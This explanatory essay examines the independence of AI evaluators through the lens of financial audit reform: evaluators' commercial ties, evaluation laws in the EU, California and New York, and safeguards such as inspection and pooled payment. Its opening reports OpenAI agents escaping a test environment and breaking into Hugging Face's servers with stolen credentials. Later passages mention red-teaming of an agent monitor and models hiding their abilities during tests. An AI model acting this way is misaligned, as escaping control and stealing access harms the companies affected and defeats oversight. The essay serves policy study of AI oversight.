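Evaluators learn a lot from what employees tell them, so it matters whether employees can speak without risking their jobs. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

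On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quoted OpenAI's first statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

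The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

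Neither side has published the messages or documents in dispute, so outsiders can't judge who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since a company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs to control what information gets out and through whom. It also kept working with METR, which is some evidence that it was not trying to shut METR out. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week attempt to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which METR found several new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI announced its agreement with METR as an assessor.

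Even if OpenAI was right, its employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator. The next employee who notices something worrying may send the question to the legal department instead of answering it, and METR might never find out.

The law protects the flow of information to auditors much better than to AI evaluators, who have only the rights their contracts provide. American rules forbid a company's officers from misleading or improperly pressuring its auditor. In the UK, an auditor can demand information directly from employees, and knowingly giving a misleading answer is a crime.

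California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some AI company staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern to METR could have less protection than one who took it to the attorney general, even though METR would probably understand it better.

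### What ties professional firms to AI companies

A large accounting or consulting firm could supply far more evaluators than METR can. But such firms are also among the AI companies' best customers, and some help sell their products.

PwC agreed in 2024 to give ChatGPT Enterprise to about 100,000 staff, becoming OpenAI's largest business customer and the first firm to resell the product. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 employees, and the two planned to develop products together for regulated industries. KPMG and EY have large alliances with Microsoft. Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic made Accenture an evaluator.

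If these firms were auditing the AI companies' accounts, the SEC's independence rules would bar many of these ties:

| Tie between the firm and the AI company | Would the SEC let the firm audit the company's accounts? |
|---|---|
| The firm buys the company's models for its own staff | Usually yes, if it is an ordinary customer |
| The firm resells the models or markets them jointly | No |
| The firm owns shares in the company | No |
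| The firm designs the company's financial computer systems | No, in almost all cases |
| The firm gives the company tax advice | Usually yes, if the company's audit committee approves |

In 2004 an SEC judge barred EY, a Big Four firm, from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because it had broken the ban on joint business with a company it audited, the software maker PeopleSoft. EY had built some of PeopleSoft's software into a product of its own, paid royalties on it, and earned consulting fees from installing PeopleSoft's systems. A firm that resells ChatGPT or builds products with Anthropic has much the same interest in its partner's success, because reporting that the partner's model was unsafe would mean criticising something it sells.

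The independence rules can also restrict the auditor of a company that invests in an AI company. Deloitte audits Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025. When an audit client has significant influence over another company, the SEC generally treats that company as part of the client, unless it is too small to matter. Deloitte can buy OpenAI's models for its in-house tools as an ordinary customer, but reselling them, as PwC does, would probably put its independence from Microsoft at risk. Deloitte might therefore have fewer commercial ties to OpenAI than the other large firms do, but an important client of Deloitte would still lose money if OpenAI did.

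EY audits both Amazon and Alphabet, which have invested in Anthropic. Whether the same rule applies there depends on how much influence those investments give the two companies.

All of this concerns financial audits. The SEC's rules don't apply to a firm that tests whether a model can help build a weapon. Accountants' professional standards require independence for any formal assurance opinion, including one about AI, so a firm that resells a company's model would have trouble signing one about that model. But the firm can avoid that requirement by calling the same work testing or advice. Accenture isn't an accounting firm, so those standards don't bind it.

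Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture seems to pass this test easily, because $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. Enron looked just as minor to Andersen as a whole, but Andersen's Houston office depended on it. Faculty had only a few hundred staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026. If most of Faculty's evaluation work comes from Anthropic, the people who write the reports will depend on Anthropic even though Accenture does not.

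### What the law requires

The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them for serious risks, but lets them do this internally. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which requires them to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Because few evaluators exist, companies could use the second exception often.

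OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

California requires large AI developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, they must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

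New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. It does not require them to hire an independent evaluator either.

| Place | Must a developer use an outside assessor? | Must the assessor be independent? |
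|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if it has signed the code of practice, with exceptions | Yes |
| California | No, but it must disclose whether it did | No |
| New York, from 2027 | No, but it must disclose how it handles risks | No |

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic says it signed, American developers also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge can be useful while companies want to look responsible, but an evaluator can't enforce it if a company changes its mind.

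### Proposals for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations know the practical difficulties, but they would also gain work if governments adopted the plan.

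They want auditors to use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims, and to examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. A developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, or protect the model well but leave staff accounts open to thieves. An audit of only the released product would miss both. The audit should also expire when its assumptions stop being true, because a report on a model the company has since updated may mislead people.

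Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1** is the best of what evaluators do now, and would be the minimum for all leading developers.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and covers more of its operations. The most advanced companies should reach it soon.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

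This would make it harder to present weak evaluations as strong ones. Accountants who find no errors word their reports differently after a quick review than after a full audit, so readers can tell how thorough the check was. AI companies now describe almost any outside testing as an independent evaluation.

Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial ties, set standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a redacted version. If a regulator had read METR's unredacted findings in November, readers would not have had to rely on METR and Anthropic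 alone.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that someone can verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may score well on published tests because training taught it to do well on them. Accountants can check a balance sheet because their profession spent more than a century agreeing on what it should contain. Without such agreement, Cotra thinks the evidence itself has to be public so that others can debate it.

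Brundage and colleagues in effect reply that publication can't solve the problem, because some of the evidence has to stay secret and needs an expert to interpret it. Secrecy is sometimes justified, but outside researchers can't improve a method they have never seen, and new evaluators can't learn from it. A company could often publish how an evaluator reached its estimate without publishing the figures that went into it. METR did roughly this when it described the kinds of evidence Anthropic had redacted.

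### Whether the audit precedent fits

Few organisations evaluate leading AI models, because the work needs people who could earn far more by building models and because developers give few outsiders access. Mergers played no part in this, whereas they helped reduce the number of large accounting firms to the Big Four.

Developers have sensible reasons to limit how many evaluators get deep access. If each evaluator had a 2 percent chance a year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 percent a year with four evaluators and 15 percent with eight. Developers also have to spend time answering each evaluator's questions. So they will tend to give the most access to evaluators they already trust, which is how METR came to work for both Anthropic and OpenAI. A mistaken assumption in METR's methods could therefore affect judgements about several companies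 at once.

DeAngelo's theory of why large audit firms are honest applies poorly to AI evaluators, because it depends on an auditor having many other clients to lose. With the invented figures from the audit example, the theory required more than 50 other clients, and there aren't 50 leading AI developers. If an evaluator worked with five of them, then even if the other four all dropped it after a scandal, honesty would pay only if the chance of exposure were above 12.5 percent, and redactions make exposure less likely.

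Non-profits partly avoid this problem because the companies don't fund them, but the companies can still withdraw access. Of the eight company reviews that METR listed among its updates between January and early November 2026, six concerned Anthropic and two concerned OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would keep its donors but lose much of what makes its work interesting to them. METR has criticised Anthropic anyway, which is the best evidence so far that non-profits can withstand this pressure.

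Accenture or a Big Four firm would have thousands of other clients, but those clients buy consulting or audits and might not leave if a small unit were too lenient with an AI company. The big firms have money, secure systems and people in many countries, all of which matter if the number of models to test keeps growing. They also know how to run a large examination to a written standard. But hardly any of their staff can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, so for the hardest questions they would have to hire from the same small group of specialists.

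AI evaluation has not become concentrated in large firms so far, but it could if those firms hired the evaluators. Accenture got its evaluation team by buying Faculty, and a Big Four firm could buy another start-up. Nobody can buy METR, because a non-profit has no shareholders to sell it, but a firm with a billion dollars to spend could hire many of its staff.

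## Which remedies have worked in audit and what they suggest for AI

Legislators and regulators have tried for more than twenty years to make auditors more independent and give large companies more choice of auditor. Public inspection has the best evidence of working, while most attempts to bring in new auditors have had little effect on the largest companies. AI evaluators now face some of the same problems, including commercial ties to the companies they check, so the results of these reforms suggest what might help them.

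### Banning consulting for audit clients

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American auditors from selling eight services, including bookkeeping, to the listed companies they audit. The client's audit committee, the directors who hire and supervise the auditor, must approve most other services in advance. Since 2016 the UK has also capped what an auditor can earn from permitted services, generally at 70 percent of its average audit fee from the same client.

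Regulators can easily enforce bans on auditors selling consulting to their audit clients, because companies publish how much they pay their auditors and for which services. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the American ban improved audits, because it came at the same time as the PCAOB and new rules on internal controls. Earlier research found little harm from most consulting, so any gain probably came from preventing a few disasters like Enron.

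The ban did not keep audit firms out of consulting. PwC sold its consulting business to IBM in 2002 and later built another, which can advise any company that PwC does not audit. The main drawback is that clients have fewer eligible auditors. British companies also complain of extra expense when the fee cap stops them from using their auditor for closely related assurance work.

### Inspecting the auditors

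The best test of inspection arose because China and several European countries for years refused to let in inspectors from the PCAOB, which has to inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' internal controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admitted the inspectors may have had better auditors anyway, but all the companies were subject to American securities law.

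Strict oversight also drives small firms out. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms gave up their American listed clients between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left tended to be the worse ones, and their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a company might fail. The exits improved audits but left companies with fewer firms to choose from.

Suppose that satisfying the inspectors costs a firm £500,000 a year in systems and staff. That is £2,000 per audit for a Big Four firm with 250 public interest audits, and £100,000 per audit for a challenger with five, about half the average fee for a challenger's audit. Having so few audits is common in the UK, where 24 of the 40 firms that audited public interest entities in 2024 did ten or fewer of these audits, according to the FRC.

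Fines can lead firms to withdraw from large audits. The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026) reports that the firm is trying to return to large British audits, having retreated from them after it was fined for shortcomings.

### Helping smaller firms grow

The FRC's Scalebox programme is meant to lower these costs. It gives firms with few public interest clients private feedback on their audits and advice on their systems. Under a strand announced in September 2025, firms that commit to investing in quality management may face less formal inspection and supervision in 2026 and 2027.

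It is too early to say whether Scalebox works, and the new strand will make that harder to find out because the FRC will inspect some of the firms with the weakest results less often. Fewer inspections make sense only if the firms spend what they save on better systems. Hannes Verwey, a partner at the challenger PKF Littlejohn, told the journalist Richard Crump that expanding in this market means upgrading technology, audit methods and risk management across the whole firm.

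In 2008, GAO considered a shared office of technical experts that small firms could consult, the way large firms consult their head offices. Some people it interviewed pointed out that auditors rarely used the advice the SEC already offered, because they expected slow answers or feared drawing attention to their problems.

### Tendering and rotation

Under EU rules that took effect in 2016, a listed company must normally change its audit firm after ten years. Countries can allow twenty years if the company invites competing bids halfway through, and the UK chose this option.

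Greg Simpson, head of UK audit at Forvis Mazars, told Crump that the rotation rules had let mid-sized firms compete for audits they would not otherwise have been invited to bid for. These challengers' share of FTSE 350 audits rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 13 percent in 2023, and the number of firms auditing FTSE 250 companies rose from eight to eleven by 2024. But the challengers' share then stopped growing, and some of the earlier growth came from the Big Four giving up smaller clients, which they might have done without rotation.

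This is roughly what companies had predicted. In a 2003 GAO survey, 66 percent of Fortune 1000 companies expected compulsory rotation to leave the American audit market at least as concentrated as before. Rotation gives firms more chances to bid, but it doesn't add any firms able to audit a multinational.

Changing auditors also costs money. If a new firm's first audit costs 30 percent more, changing every ten years adds an average of 3 percent a year, and changing every five years adds 6 percent. The loss of knowledge may matter more. A new auditor can notice what the old one had stopped questioning, but it does not yet know the company's weak points, such as a subsidiary that has always had trouble counting its stock.

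Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead audit partner to change every five years but lets the firm stay, which is cheaper than changing firms. Many people GAO interviewed expected partner rotation to provide some of the benefit of a fresh look.

### Two auditors, or a reserved share

French companies that publish group accounts have long had to appoint two audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion. This gives smaller firms experience they seldom get elsewhere. Mazars, now part of Forvis Mazars, was for many years one of the auditors of BNP Paribas, a bank with operations in dozens of countries.

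The evidence on quality and cost is less clear. If each firm audits half of the company, most of the work still gets only one full check. Denmark dropped its joint audit rule in 2005, and Claus Holm and Frank Thinggaard found that fees fell at first for companies that moved to one auditor, but only where one of the two firms had been dominant.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended compulsory joint audit to increase challenger firms' capacity and companies' choice of auditor (Tyrie, 2019, *CMA's final report for statutory audit market study*). According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the CMA also considered capping the Big Four's market share, but saw several problems with this and preferred joint audit.

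Ministers replaced joint audit with a milder plan called managed shared audit, set out in the UK Government's *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance* (2022). A FTSE 350 company would have had to give a challenger a meaningful part of its audit, usually by appointing it to certain subsidiaries, unless it chose a challenger for the whole audit. The challenger's part was to cover at least 10 percent of the group's audit fees, revenue, profits or assets, and preferably closer to 30 percent. Of the 34 respondents who discussed foreign subsidiaries, 82 percent wanted to leave them out, mostly because of cost, complexity and the challengers' limited abilities. But challengers can't learn to audit a multinational by auditing only its British parts, so the government decided to let companies include foreign subsidiaries.

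The Big Four preferred a market share cap to shared audit. Most challenger firms opposed a cap because they expected the Big Four to keep the best clients and give up the rest. The Big Four's retreat from smaller companies suggests the challengers were right to worry.

The government planned to keep a cap in reserve, partly so that if a large firm collapsed, the regulator could limit how many of its clients the other large firms took on. This might also have encouraged the failed firm's staff to join challengers. No such cap existed when Andersen collapsed, and most of its clients went to the other large firms.

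### Separating audit inside the Big Four

In 2020 the FRC asked the Big Four to run their British audit practices separately from their other work without breaking up the firms. All four met its deadline, according to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024). Each audit practice now has a board with a majority of independent members, publishes its own profit and loss account, and should earn at least 75 percent of its revenue from audit work. The practice pays market prices for help from the firm's tax and valuation specialists, and neither side may permanently subsidise the other. Audit partners get no bonus for selling other services.

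CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026) reports that the firms spent the most time deciding which specialists belonged inside the audit practice and what to charge for the others. In 2023, EY abandoned its plan to split its whole worldwide business in two, partly because partners disagreed about which tax experts the audit side would keep.

The separate accounts show that audit can be profitable on its own. Independent directors told CPIA that some audit practices were doing better than the rest of their firms. In 2024 audit income grew faster than other income at seven of the eight largest British firms. This evidence weakens the old suspicion that firms sell audits cheaply to win consulting work.

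Separation may also have improved audits, but CPIA's evidence comes largely from conversations with the firms and the independent directors they appointed. CPIA acknowledges that it can't isolate the effect of separation, because the firms were also adopting new quality standards and the FRC was supervising them more closely. The American Big Four improved their inspection results sharply without this separation. The firms that separated called the cost significant and doubted that much smaller firms could bear it.

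### Limiting liability and raising outside money

Audit firms have long asked for a limit on what courts can make them pay. In the UK's consultation, all of the Big Four and the large challengers said a cap would make the market more resilient. In GAO's 2008 survey, 61 percent of smaller audit firms said liability reform would be at least somewhat effective in increasing their market share. A cap could save a firm from a ruinous verdict and make small auditors less afraid to take on large clients.

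A liability cap also reduces the financial incentive for careful work. Suppose, with invented figures, that $200,000 of extra testing would cut the chance of missing a $500 million fraud by 0.1 percentage points. For an auditor liable for the whole loss, the tests would reduce expected liability by $500,000. With liability capped at $50 million, they would reduce it by only $50,000, which is less than they cost.

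Germany has capped auditors' liability for negligence for decades, yet the Big Four still audit nearly all of its largest companies. After the Wirecard scandal, Germany raised the cap for listed companies' auditors from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. A cap would not have saved Andersen, because clients left over a criminal charge against the firm.

Outside ownership has a longer record, through private equity. In 2008, 61 percent of smaller firms told GAO that easier access to capital would do little or nothing to help them win audit clients, because they lacked qualified accountants. Investors have since paid for many mergers among mid-sized firms, and fees for some routine audits rose afterwards. None of these firms has yet become a serious rival to the Big Four for the largest audits. British law still requires qualified auditors to hold most of the votes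 in an audit firm. Ministers planned to ask whether to change this, according to ICAEW's *Government letter reveals audit reform intentions* (2025).

GAO's 2008 review covered most of these ideas, along with breaking up the largest firms. It found wide support for none of them and made no recommendations. Only a break-up would have created more large firms immediately. In GAO's earlier survey, 79 percent of companies opposed one, and people GAO interviewed feared that the smaller successor firms would lose the expertise needed for complicated audits.

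### The British reform bill

After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, three official reviews examined British auditing. The government's 2022 plan would have replaced the FRC with a stronger statutory regulator that could punish company directors for serious failures in their accounts. The plan also included shared audit, a reserve power to cap market shares and a legal basis for separating audit from firms' other work.

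The Conservative government shelved the bill in November 2023, according to City AM's *IoD boss joins criticism of Peter Kyle’s U-turn on Audit reform*. Labour revived it in 2024, but by September 2025 it had dropped shared audit and the cap. In January 2026 the minister responsible, Blair McDougall (2026), told a parliamentary committee that the government would not even consult on the remaining reforms.

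McDougall's reasons were that some of the reforms would raise companies' costs when the government's priority was growth, that audits and their regulation had improved since Carillion, and that Parliament had little time. He still hoped to give the FRC a proper legal footing later.

Matthew Gill, in *The government is wrong to ditch plans*, answered each of the government's reasons for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Ministers had presented the new regulator as a way to promote growth as recently as September 2025, and they had found time to create a football regulator. Gill accepted that the FRC had improved but pointed out that better management can't give it the powers it lacks. It can punish only directors who are accountants, it has no power to promote competition in auditing, and nearly 40 percent of its income is voluntary contributions from the people it regulates.

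*Accounts and Accountability*, from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, had called each of the plan's main proposals harmful, including compulsory second auditors and the reorganisation of the Big Four.

Losing shared audit may matter little, since nobody had tried it and the challengers' inspection results were poor. The regulator's missing powers seem more serious, because separation depends on the Big Four's continued consent and would be hard to enforce if one of them withdrew.

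The government has since turned to cutting companies' costs. In September it announced changes to company reporting that it expects to save businesses more than £450 million a year (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Firms freed from ‘pen-pushing paperwork’ and costly red tape*, 2026). It is also considering exempting more companies from audit (Umesh, *UK consultation considers wider audit exemption for medium-sized firms*, 2026). A wider exemption would probably take work from smaller audit firms, which have already been leaving the market.

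### What could carry over to AI evaluators

Some of the safeguards people now propose for AI evaluators have a long history in audit, and others have hardly any.

| Safeguard | Record so far | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the checkers | Good evidence in audit | Untested |
| Public notice when a checker leaves | Routine in audit | Untested |
| Payment through a pool or regulator | None for listed companies' audits, one successful trial in pollution audits | Partly in use, through government institutes |
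| Assignment by a third party | The same trial, and mixed results in English councils | Mostly untested |
| Different models for company and checker | None | Untested |

#### Payment and assignment

GAO described a scheme in which companies would buy insurance to protect their investors against false accounts, and the insurers, not the companies, would choose and pay the auditors. Most people it consulted disliked the idea, and insurers might not have wanted the business.

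The best evidence comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

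The experiment made all of these changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than the chance that an AI model will deceive its developer.

Assigning auditors centrally can go wrong, as it has in England. Public Sector Audit Appointments chooses auditors and sets fees for nearly all English councils, so a council can't shop for a lenient auditor. But fees were low and few auditors had the right experience, and auditors finished only about 1 percent of the 2022/23 audits on time.

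A pool for AI evaluation would therefore have to pay well. If five leading developers each contributed $40 million a year, it would have $200 million, as much as Accenture alone expects to invest annually in its evaluation work with Anthropic. Developers would reasonably want to refuse an evaluator with ties to a rival, and the body running the pool could let them if they gave a reason. It could also change the person leading each evaluation every few years, as American law requires for audit partners, without losing the evaluating organisation's knowledge of the developer. Replacing the whole organisation would make less sense while there are so few evaluators.

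#### Publication

An American listed company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. It must also file a letter in which the former auditor states whether it agrees with what the company disclosed. Investors therefore learn of a dispute without seeing the audit files.

AI developers could accept the same rule at almost no cost and without revealing how they build their models. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw without anyone outside knowing, which this rule would have prevented. A developer could still avoid embarrassment by never appointing an evaluator, so the rule would work best alongside a legal duty to have one.

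#### Inspection

Lamoreaux's results suggest that the mere possibility of inspection makes auditors stricter. An inspector of AI evaluators could read evidence a developer had redacted from a public report and judge whether it supported the report's conclusions.

Inspection would be harder to set up than it was in audit, because AI evaluators have no agreed standards for an inspector to apply. The fixed cost could also push out small evaluators, as it did small audit firms. The pool could pay for the inspections, and inspectors could begin by checking only whether each conclusion follows from the evidence, without requiring a particular method. The first inspectors would probably have to come from the evaluators, so they would need rules against inspecting a former employer.

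#### Different models

An evaluator that uses a company's own model to look for flaws in that company's products may miss the same flaws the company missed. No audit regulator has tried requiring a checker to use different tools. Joint audit in France, where two firms audit the same company, comes closest, but both firms could now be using the same model.

A rule that the evaluator must use another developer's model would be easy to enforce but might achieve little, since models from different developers make many of the same errors. Regulators could measure the overlap. Suppose they plant 200 known faults in test cases, and the company's tools and the evaluator's each miss 20. If the misses were unrelated, about two faults would get past both. If 15 do, the evaluator has caught only five of the 20 that the company missed, and the regulator could ask it to use different tools. Inventing realistic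 faults would take far more work than running a second model, because researchers do not yet know what the most dangerous faults look like.
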